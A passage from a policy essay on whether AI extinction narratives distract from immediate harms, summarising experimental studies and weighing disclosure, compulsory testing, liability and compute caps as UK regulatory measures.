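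In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Two of them included only Americans, and half of the 3,000 people in the third were British. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated AI's dangers.

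The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the third study, which had 4,800 participants.

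This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers forget about present harms, at least straight after reading them. But five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants did not have to divide a budget or draft a bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

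Talk of extinction may not be a good way to win attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that it had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health.

Institutions are more likely than readers to neglect one danger for another, because they have fixed budgets and staff. The AI Security Institute's decision to drop its focus on bias is some evidence of this. But if worry about catastrophe had simply displaced worry about economic power, Britain should have a law on frontier models by now, and it does not. The government's reluctance to regulate explains more of what has happened than competition between the two concerns does.

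### Measures that would serve both aims

Disclosure is useful to both camps, but companies still control most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That reason may be sincere, and publishing everything could speed up the race that Phillips feared. A law could instead require companies to show such evidence to a public body in confidence. Officials would then learn about dangerous abilities and how far one company had pulled ahead of the rest.

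Independent testing would serve both aims if it were compulsory. The AI Now Institute warned in an essay that Britain's testing body could become a provider of voluntary services to large companies, while Phillips wanted audits before release. A legal duty to submit to tests, with the companies paying, would do much to meet both concerns. Large firms could bear the added costs more easily than small ones, so the duty should apply only to the most capable models.

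Liability would make whoever builds or runs a system pay for the damage it causes. Martin favours it for systems that are not "secure by design". It could help a hospital that loses its records in a cyber-attack or a job applicant rejected by biased software. It would help less in a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage, and it would give no claim to a worker whose employer lawfully replaces them with a machine.

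Frontier risk and economic power need separate policies, and those policies can conflict. A cap on computing power might slow a dangerous race between AI companies, but it could also protect the companies already ahead. Breaking up those companies would spread economic power but might leave more companies in the race.
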